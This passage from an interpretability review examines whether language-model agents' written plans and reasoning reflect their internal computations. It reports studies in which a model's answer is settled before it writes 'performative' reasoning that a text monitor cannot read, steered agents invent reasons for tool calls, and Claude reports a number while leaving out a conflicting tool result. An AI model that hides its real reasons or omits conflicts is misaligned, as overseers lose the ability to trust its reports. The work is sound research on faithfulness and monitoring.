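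However, the fit with the task isn't perfect. Container names have no bearing on any action, yet they were most readable in the larger Phi-3 model without fine-tuning, at 40%. That model solved 19% of the puzzles.

None of these models wrote a state or plan. Li and colleagues didn't change the features they found, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether the models use those features.

### Planners that write out the state

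Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified delivery task with one aeroplane. They used three kinds of training plan. *Optimal* plans came from a conventional planning program. *Random walks* were short sequences of valid actions chosen at random, with the final state as the goal. Enhanced random walks never revisited a state. For each kind of plan, they trained one version that wrote only actions and another that also wrote the full state after every action.

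The versions that wrote only actions solved about 99% of new problems. To probe a model, the researchers let it write a plan, stopped it at a random step and appended each possible next action in turn, valid or not. They trained linear probes on the activations at the appended action's tokens.

Valid and invalid actions were almost perfectly separable from the middle layers upwards, with F1 scores close to 1 for every kind of training. Writing out the states made no significant difference, but the scores had almost no room to improve, so written states may still affect activations. The result does show that probes can distinguish valid from invalid actions using the activations of a planner that has never written a description of the world.

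Probes for facts about the state gave mixed results. In the models trained on random walks without written states, a linear probe perfectly detected whether the robot arm was empty but couldn't reliably identify which block was on which. In the delivery task, the location of a package was the hardest fact to read. The scoring may partly explain these results. With five blocks, there are 20 possible statements like "A is on B", and at most four can be true at once, whereas the arm is empty about half the time. Emami and colleagues also suggest this imbalance as an explanation.

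This result is odd, because taking block A off block B is valid only if A is on B, and probes could read the validity of actions almost perfectly. The information must be available somewhere. Perhaps the model works out the relation only for the two blocks named in the action and keeps no list of the others at that point, much as the container models stored the crown's location at the word "crown". If so, the activations would represent "A is on B" when the action depends on it, but a probe for the whole arrangement at once would fail. The published scores don't show whether this is what happens, or whether writing "A is on B" makes the relation easier to read from the activations.

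The researchers also compared the activations with the probabilities the models gave each action. They counted how often a model ranked every valid next action above every invalid one. Without written states, models trained on ordinary random walks did this in 80% of Blocksworld plans and 82% of delivery plans. Models trained on enhanced walks did so in 36% and 33%, and models trained on optimal plans in 9% and 4%. Yet the activations of the models trained on optimal plans separated valid from invalid actions as well as those of any other models.

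Emami and colleagues compare this with other findings that models "know more than they say", but the case is weaker than that phrase suggests. A model trained on optimal plans learns to predict good actions. It should never write a valid but pointless action or an invalid one, so training gives it no reason to assign either a higher probability than the other. Still, the result is a useful warning about inferring a model's picture of the world from its outputs. It also adds to what Li and colleagues found by training on sequences with random detours. In their task, the detours made every level of abstraction less readable, including the fullest one. Random exploration therefore doesn't automatically produce a more complete picture inside the model, even if it teaches the model to predict more of the valid actions.

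On problems with six to ten blocks, the models trained on ordinary random walks reached none of the goals, though their activations still separated valid from invalid actions well. A model can therefore fail at planning even when a relevant feature can be read from its activations, although knowing which moves are legal is a small part of finding a path to a goal. Emami and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, and they say it's unclear whether the features they found play any part in planning.

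### The map inside a grid-world agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before each move. They gave it a text picture of a grid with walls, an agent and a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and the agent could see the whole grid. They took activations from the last few tokens before the reasoning and after it. They then trained a probe to predict what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. Applying the probe to every cell produced a map of the grid.

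Before the model began reasoning, a non-linear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and up to 76% on the 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe identified 39%. The map from the non-linear probe was blurred. It marked the correct cells for the agent and the goal in most cases, but it also marked several neighbouring cells and was poor on walls. When the probe's output was limited to a single cell for the agent or the goal, that cell was on average less than two steps from the correct one, even on the largest grids.

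The researchers take the gap between the probes as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The design of the linear probe gives a simpler explanation. For each type of cell, it calculates a score of the form

u·h + v₁x + v₂y + b,

where *h* is the activation and *x* and *y* are the coordinates. The activation can raise or lower this score for the whole grid, but it can't change how the score varies from one cell to the next. That is a severe handicap for locating an agent that stands somewhere different each time. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, gave a linear probe separate outputs for every cell, and it classified 96% of cells correctly in the same model. The complete map was right 72% of the time. Always guessing the commonest label for each position would get 61% of the cells and none of the complete maps. Their grid was much smaller, only 5 by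 5, and the prompt listed the known cells, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But as with Othello, it would be unwise to call a feature complicated because one linear probe missed it.

The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before the written reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model reorganises its activations around the next action. Their attempt to decode plans supports this. They trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once from three activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it. But for runs of five moves or more, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. With these, the network got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time.

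Random guessing would predict all five moves correctly only about once in a thousand attempts, so 7.3% is far above chance. However, an agent heading in one direction will often keep going that way for several moves, so a decoder that had found only the general direction would also do far better than chance. The researchers designed the decoder so that later predictions couldn't build on earlier ones, and a larger decoder did no better overall than a medium-sized one. This makes it unlikely that the decoder was solving the grid itself, but a decoder that just repeated one direction would pass both checks.

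A decoder can also miss information that the model has. The model's next move is almost certain by the end of its reasoning, yet the decoder predicted it only 66.5% of the time, so the decision was evidently also stored outside the activations the decoder read. Similarly, the fall in map accuracy may not mean that the agent has lost the map, since it can still attend to the grid and to whatever its reasoning said about it.

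### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

Besides recovering the true state, probes can show how an agent misrepresents it. If the agent's mistakes make sense given the map decoded from its activations, that is a reason to think the map is the agent's own. Harding proposed this test of misrepresentation.

At each step, Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's move with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Among the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from a faulty picture of the world rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

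The 58% is weaker evidence than it seems. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on the true grid has a fair chance of being right by luck on a slightly shifted map. The true grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, with about 87% of moves optimal when averaged over the grid sizes. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should have predicted its moves better. The researchers attribute this result to reducing a blurred map to a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid, but each extra candidate also gives a move another way to count as right.

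A direct test is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on a grid in which the agent or the goal has moved, copies some of the activations into a run on the original grid, and checks whether the model now moves as if the grid had changed. Arghal and colleagues found no effect when they patched single layers at the tokens where their probes had read the map. Patching changed the agent's moves only when they replaced all layers at once, at either the tokens of the grid itself or the last token before the action. Success at those tokens is the least informative, because replacing every activation at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and doing so just before the action is close to copying the other run's answer.

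A map can be decoded at certain tokens, but nobody has shown that the agent uses the copy stored there. It might use another copy, or several together. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open. In the word-grid experiments of Matsutani and colleagues, by contrast, erasing the decoded map made the model's answers worse.

One of their behavioural tests suggests that the agent's choices have a cause that such a map would miss. The agent reached the goal every time when it needed a key to unlock a door first. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Wrong moves were rare, but 75% of them went towards the key. When there were two equally short paths and one contained a useless key, the agent collected it in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned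 an association in training, such as that keys bring progress in games. If so, the ordinary meaning of "key" interfered with the task, as the gardening words did in Blocksworld. Their probes looked only for the agent, the goal, walls and open cells, so the results don't show whether the activations represented the key as something worth having. A plan consisting only of "head for the goal" would also leave out the key's influence.

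### Action values and the choice of action

A map alone doesn't determine which action an agent should take, so Luo and colleagues looked for information about how good each available action is. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 in 5-by-5 grids where the agent can see only the four cells next to it. The prompt lists every cell seen so far. All three models did badly, often going back and forth between the same cells. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 13% of grids, and the other two reached it in 55% and 58%.

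The researchers defined the value of an action as

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g),

where sₐ is the cell the action leads to, *g* is the goal and *d* is the length of the shortest path on the known part of the map, with unknown cells treated as open. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product that fits an instruction. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so they ran the model 40 times from each click and averaged the rewards. They then tested whether the probe could identify which of two clicks had the higher average. For every decision, they recorded whether the probe and the agent's own choice were each right.

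| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

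In the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of states, and the reverse almost never happened. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their actions but do not reliably use it. This appears to be match without use, the weak form of the surface claim.

The probe may have computed the action values itself rather than read them from the model. It was trained on the correct values in 1,200 grids, while the agents had no training on the task, so it might work out the values from the position, the goal and the nearby walls even if the model doesn't. The researchers' best evidence against this is that the probe also ranked moves correctly where a wall forces a detour, and where straight-line distance gives the wrong answer. A weighted sum of raw walls and positions generally couldn't do that easily, so the model probably does some of the pathfinding.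 This doesn't show whether the model uses the result to choose its moves. In WebShop, the researchers kept only decisions where the model's repeated samples included different products, so the figure of about 40% doesn't apply to every click an agent makes.

These results also fit poorly with those of Arghal and colleagues, who used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, and attributed many of its errors to a blurred map. In the smaller grid, the map was sharp and the model still chose badly. One difference is that Luo and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to low. Perhaps the model needs written reasoning to act on the values that probes can read, but nobody has compared low and higher reasoning effort in the same grid.

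Luo and colleagues then intervened, first by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe used to read values. Pushes just large enough to change the probe's reading had little effect on which action the model preferred. Larger pushes changed the preference at some layers, with no consistent pattern. The best direction for reading a property from the activations is often not the one that changes the output.

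They then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport. For the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and recorded the change in the activation, Δh, and the change in the decoded values, Δv. They fitted a matrix *B* that minimises

Σ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where the wᵢ are weights on the training pairs and λ discourages large entries in *B*. To favour an action, they multiplied *B* by the desired change in values and added the result to the activation. In the later layers this shifted the model's preferences more consistently than pushing along the probe's direction did. Random changes of the same size, and versions with the training pairs or the numbers in the edit shuffled, didn't produce the same pattern.

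This intervention gives better causal evidence than a probe alone can, but it doesn't isolate the effect of *value*. Blocking a cell changes the value of a move, but it also changes, for example, whether the model represents the way as blocked, and *B* will include whatever usually changes along with the values. The intervention shows that the model's choice responds to activation changes associated with value, which could include more direct signals about where to go.

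When the researchers let the probe choose the better action and used *B* to push the model towards it, performance improved in every case. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. There were 100 test grids, so the two smaller gains amount to six and nine extra grids. In WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B gained the most, with its average reward rising from 0.358 to 0.452. The grid controller also replaced any proposed move into a known wall with the move the probe rated highest, so part of the improvement in the grid may have come from that correction and not from the change in activations. The probe had also learned from correct answers, so the controller gave the agent help it didn't have on its own.

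The prompts told the agents to return one action and no explanation. The study therefore provides evidence about whether the agents use the decoded features, but doesn't test whether written plans match those features. If one of these agents had written "the way up is blocked, so going right is better" and then gone up, the sentence would have matched the decoded value but failed to predict the move. If it had written "up is the shortest way", the sentence would have matched the action but contradicted the decoded value. An agent with this gap between value and choice could write either sentence. Finding out which it tends to write would require probing the values and reading the plan in the same run.

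## Probes for decisions made before the reasoning is written

A written plan may only report a choice the model made while reading the prompt. If a probe at the end of the container prompt can already predict that the agent will grab the letter, the agent's later remark that the letter is the nearest object may not have caused the choice.

### Following a choice through the text

To find out when a model settles on a choice, researchers stop at successive points in its reasoning and try to predict the final choice. They can train a probe on the activations up to each point, or they can use *forced answering*, as Lanham and colleagues did, which means cutting the reasoning off and asking the model for its choice. They also give the same unfinished text to a *monitor*, a second language model that predicts the first model's choice. If the probe succeeds where the monitor fails, the activations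 contain information about the choice that the text doesn't yet show.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They call reasoning *performative* when a model keeps writing as if it were still deliberating, although its activations already strongly favour one answer. Their easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

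A linear probe on a single token averaged 32% accuracy across the reasoning on MMLU, little better than guessing. The researchers therefore used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight αᵢ to give each token so far and predicts from the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the activation at token *i*. This probe reached 88%. When they trained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%, about chance, so it wasn't simply memorising.

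### Easy and hard questions

On the easier questions, the probe and forced answering predicted both models' final answers well from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On the harder ones, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so harder questions reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. Because this measure compares rates of improvement, a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero.

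On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. After the model wrote in its reasoning that the question was about Python 3, the written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

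Smaller models related to R1 generally needed more reasoning before a probe could predict their answers to the MMLU questions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe stayed near chance until the second half of the reasoning. This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model has to rely on its written reasoning when it can't reach the answer in one pass.

The monitor's instructions probably widened the gap on easy questions. They barred the monitor from solving the question itself and required it to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. A knowledgeable reader could often have predicted the answer from the question alone, so the gap measures what the reasoning disclosed, not everything a reader could have inferred.

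### Backtracking

Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" might not reflect real reconsideration if the model's answer was already fixed. Boppana and colleagues tested this by separating out the responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In R1's MMLU responses, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in this group and 4.5% in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

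The paper's counts show that such moments were about twice as common when the probe was less confident. This is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a sudden change in the probe's prediction, but this wasn't true on GPQA. GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and changing the window size altered the results substantially. A written "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is less settled on that question, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changed.

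### Tool calls before the first word

Agents constantly choose whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a request and a list of tools, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call one. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

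Just before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The score dipped early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The probes predicted the same choice before the reasoning as at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed its choice or the first prediction was wrong.

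The prompt may explain much of this early success. If no listed tool fits the request, a competent model probably won't call one. In one benchmark, the cases with a suitable tool came from a different collection than the cases without, and the probe could have picked up differences between the collections. The main results don't include a comparison with a classifier that sees only the prompt text. The activations may therefore have encoded that a suitable tool was available, which would strongly predict a tool call without being a decision to make one.

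### Steering the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried to change the choice by *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning, separately for cases with a tool call (μ₊) and without one (μ₋), and calculated

v = μ₊ − μ₋ and h′ = h + αv,

where *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away.

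Overall, they report that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results at the strongest steering setting, with 100 cases for each direction. When2Call tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, answering directly, asking for information and declining. The BFCL set pairs requests that fit the tools with requests that don't.

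| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B with reasoning, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B with reasoning, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none of the choices, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. This is good evidence that something in the tool-call direction affects the action.

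The steering result is weaker evidence that the model had decided before it started writing. The vector came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and its final response. Adding it may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action, or it may have directly changed the probability of the words that begin a tool call. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning than without, which would be surprising if the reasoning had no effect on the action. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would have been a better test of an early decision.

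### Reasons for a steered choice

When steering reversed a choice, the written reasoning often included a justification for the new one. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered. Under steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the user might want the song and that only the volume tool was available, then set the volume to 100.

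Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the changes into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the response contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

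Long, hesitant reasoning was more common when steering suppressed a tool call. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally searched for one straight away. Under steering, it wrote at length about whether the city's name needed a state, then asked the user for more details.

These cases are useful because the researchers added one cause of the action themselves, and the written reasoning gives other reasons. The text therefore fails the completeness test. But the invented reasons may still have helped cause the action. The steering could have led the model to write that the volume tool was suitable, and that sentence could then have made the tool call more likely. To find out, the researchers would have had to edit the reasoning after steering the model.

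### Decisions that form during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that the decision came much later. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning, as an assistant that followed a group conversation and had to choose whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right in only about 13% of cases.

Mendi and Bent also controlled for differences between prompts. Many examples that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, while many that called for silence came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could have scored well by distinguishing the sources. They therefore tested the probe within groups of similar scenarios and compared it with a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation.

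Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the text classifier's 0.631. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. On a version of the model trained to answer directly, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt. It could therefore detect a choice at that point when the model was about to act on it.

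The flat scores in the middle are less convincing. Mendi and Bent used linear probes on single tokens, which failed in Boppana and colleagues' tests even when an attention probe could predict the answer. The decision might have formed earlier, at tokens these probes didn't read. The result from before the reasoning also applies mainly to their short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, the probe found a modest early signal that the text classifier missed.

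Experiments that removed or altered the reasoning suggest that it affected the model's decisions. Without reasoning, the original model spoke in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The content of the first half of the reasoning therefore had some influence on the decision, even though the probe couldn't yet predict it.

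Models may be more likely to decide before writing their reasoning when the decision is easy. A model may be able to match a request to a tool in one forward pass, but need written reasoning to judge whether a group has missed something. This would fit the contrast between MMLU and GPQA, but the experiments on tools and conversations differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### A preference that can still change

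*The belief-action gap in language model agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B as it plans moves in a grid, where it has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four directions. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35. By the final quarter, that probability had risen to 0.92.

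The agent's commitment is defined here as the point after which its preferred direction never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the agent changed its preference six times on average before then. In decisions where the text also contained an explicit commitment, the preference settled a median of 523 tokens before the written commitment.

It settled before the explicit commitment in 99.87% of these cases. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the settling point was found by looking back from the end and will nearly always precede the commitment if the agent sticks to what it wrote. The lead of 523 tokens is more informative, but earlier text could have described where the key was without naming a direction, so a careful reader might also have worked out the next move by then.

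Added text could still change a settled preference. The researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct. In cases where the agent eventually made a different move from that second choice, the sentence changed its preferred direction every time the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. "Commitment" here therefore means only that the preference didn't change during the agent's own reasoning.

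An agent can commit to a wrong choice. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared activations across repeated runs of the same agent. Greater similarity between runs was some evidence that the reasoning had stabilised, but it didn't distinguish correct conclusions from wrong ones. The runs were also similar partly because they had retrieved the same material.

### Answers that are about to be written

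Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise a different objection to probes for early decisions. Reasoning that considers several candidate answers usually names them, and just before a name appears, the activation must contain the information needed to write it. If that name is the final answer, a probe may predict the answer correctly only because it is the next thing the model will write.

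Their test uses points where the next candidate mentioned is *not* the final answer. In the container task, this might be just before the agent writes "creature" while considering an object it will eventually leave alone. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate, *M*, and another to predict the final answer, *F*, from the same activations. They then compared the two after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

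Δ = [accuracy(M) − chance(M)] − [accuracy(F) − chance(F)].

A large positive Δ means that the activations reveal what the model is about to mention much better than what it will finally choose.

In a synthetic reasoning task, the probes for Qwen3.5-4B predicted the next candidate 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). The difference between these two margins over chance, Δ, was about 0.70. For Llama 3.1 8B, Δ was 0.575. The probe's accuracy rose from 18% at sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the correct answer in its conclusion to 86% at one token before. Someone who tested the probe only at one token before the answer might have concluded that it had found a decision.

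The low accuracy for the final answer could have meant that the probe was too weak. To check this, the researchers added an artificial signal for the answer to the activations. The probe could detect this signal at a tenth of full strength, but that doesn't rule out a natural signal in some other form.

Han and colleagues found the opposite when they gave Qwen3-8B MMLU questions and used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above baseline when predicting the final answer, but only 23 points above baseline when predicting the next option mentioned. Even before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter, the probe predicted the final answer with accuracy 40 points above baseline.

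This also helps with another problem in the earlier MMLU results. The model usually answers easy questions correctly, so on those questions a probe that reads the correct answer looks the same as one that reads the model's own choice. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer about 80% of the time and the correct answer about 12% of the time, so it was mostly reading what the model would choose.

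Han and colleagues can't explain the reversal, because the model, task, type of probe and points in the text all changed together. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but some probes didn't train properly. They rightly don't treat those failures as evidence that the information was missing.

### How much of the earlier evidence survives

The objection from Han and colleagues does little to weaken the main measurement in *Reasoning Theater*. They acknowledge that the answer letter rarely appears before the conclusion in such multiple-choice tasks, and their own MMLU result also shows that the final answer can be readable early. They challenge the inference that the model has decided because its answer is readable.

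The objection is also weak against the tool-call probes applied before the reasoning, because at that point the model is about to start writing its reasoning, not the tool call. The missing prompt baseline is a more serious problem for those probes. The objection does apply at the end of the reasoning, where we would expect a near-perfect score because the model is about to write its choice.

The same is true of both high scores in *Why2Speak*. The directly trained model was about to output its decision when it reached the end of the prompt, and the reasoning model was about to do so when it reached the end of its reasoning. The low scores before the end of the reasoning and the experiments that changed the reasoning are therefore stronger evidence for a late decision than the high scores.

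The grid-world result is harder to explain this way. It came from forced choices, and the agent's preference strengthened similarly before it first named a direction as its decision.

None of this shows that the readable information caused the choice. In the grid world, activations at the last few tokens of reasoning predicted fairly well how decided the agent was. But pushing those activations towards a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. Replacing the activations of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision redirected 20.8% of choices at the most effective layer. Han and colleagues' steering test changed none of 400 answers, and they draw no causal conclusion from it.

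### Correct labels with incomplete reasons

An early decision is mainly a problem for a written plan's completeness. Suppose the container agent chooses the letter before it writes anything, and a feature that means "letter" helps cause it to grab the letter. The plan label "pick up the letter" then names the action correctly and passes the match and use tests. But if the agent never compared the distances, "the letter is the nearest object" isn't why it chose the letter, and the text omits the actual reason.

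The steered tool calls show the same separation between the action a model names and the reasons it gives. In the "Baby Shark" case, the reasoning correctly named the tool that the model was about to call, but left out the vector that had pushed it to make the call. Someone could have relied on the tool's name to block that call, but the stated reasons would have misled them about when the model would make it again.

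*Why2Speak* also tested whether the model's stated reason was already present before it wrote its reasoning. Mendi and Bent looked at 89 cases in which the model misidentified the kind of help a conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Before the reasoning was written, their probe's prediction matched the stated kind in 26% of cases and the correct kind in 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After it was written, the prediction matched the stated kind in 40% and the correct kind in 20%. The model may have formed its stated reason while writing, but the later activations could also have carried information from the text it had just written. The categories were also unreliable, since two human annotators chose the same one only 38% of the time.

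A written reason can be true even if the agent made its decision before writing it. The container agent could have compared the distances while reading the prompt, chosen the letter and then described that comparison accurately. To test this, a researcher could move the key closer than the letter in the prompt and apply the probe again before the agent writes anything. If the predicted choice changed to the key across many such puzzles, and didn't change when the researcher altered the order of the objects, distance would be a plausible cause of the early choice, and the agent's later sentence about the nearest object would be accurate.

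## Circuit tracing and tools that turn activations into words

A probe can only find properties that researchers thought to label. Several newer methods start from the activations and add labels afterwards. Circuit tracing breaks one computation into features and maps how they affect each other. Other tools describe an activation in words or whole sentences.

### How circuit tracing works

The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely mean anything on their own, because a model represents many more features than the vector has numbers. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse dictionary*, on a huge collection of activations. This network learns a large set of directions and reconstructs what a layer computes by adding up a few of them at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers name by reading the passages that activate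 it most strongly.

Next they take a single prompt and work out how its features affect each other. They substitute the dictionary for the layers' non-linear steps and hold the model's attention fixed at whatever it was on that prompt. With both in place, the effects simply add up. Leaving out a constant, the input to a later feature *t* is

Σ aₛwₛₜ + eₜ,

where aₛ is how active an earlier feature *s* is, wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt, and eₜ covers whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an arrow in an *attribution graph*, which runs from the tokens of the prompt to the next token. The researchers drop the weak arrows, then go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They need that check because the graph describes a stand-in for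 the model. It also can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, since they held attention fixed.

One graph comes from a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question, and at the answer they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model had worked out the number before calling the tool, but a user would assume that it came from the tool. The reply therefore fails the completeness test, even though the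 number is correct.

### Adding 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published the best-known cases in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

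Nothing in the traced routes corresponds to carrying the one, so that phrase fails the match test. The model had learned both to do sums and to explain them as people do, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method. But this doesn't support the strong form of the surface claim, because "about this big" and "ends in 5" are ordinary ideas that a model could have written.

The model also gave its explanation after the answer, which it had produced in one pass with no written steps. A carried digit that the model writes down before its answer might well affect that answer, as the altered percentage did in the television puzzle from Lanham and colleagues. The addition case is therefore good evidence about explanations that a model gives afterwards, but weaker evidence about plans it writes first.

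### Rhymes chosen in advance

In the other case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

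So the model had a feature for the word's meaning several words before it wrote the word, and the feature helped determine what it wrote. That passes the tests of match and use. The model hadn't written a plan, though, so the feature matched a word that appeared later in the poem rather than a label such as "I'll end on *rabbit*". The case shows that a model can have a plan it could have stated truthfully, which the addition case might have led us to doubt.

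### Keeping track of shuffled objects

An agent's written state may record that the agent was at Basket B, moved left, and is now at Basket A. Readers may assume that the model also updates its internal state one step at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested this on a simplified version of the problem in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. The model reads a list of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each shuffle.

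If aₜ is a shuffle and sₜ the resulting order, the obvious procedure is

sₜ = sₜ₋₁aₜ,

which takes the last order and applies the next shuffle. Inside a model, this needs a new layer for every shuffle, so 100 shuffles would take 100 layers. A shorter way exists because shuffles can be grouped freely: a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). In the first layer, the model can combine each shuffle with the one before it. In the next it can combine pairs into fours, then fours into eights. After layer *l*, the activation at position *t* holds

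aₜ₋ₖ₊₁ … aₜ, where k = 2ˡ,

and seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. Halfway through, the activation doesn't hold any order of the objects. It holds the combined effect of the last few shuffles, whatever order came before them, and an agent's textual state has no line for that.

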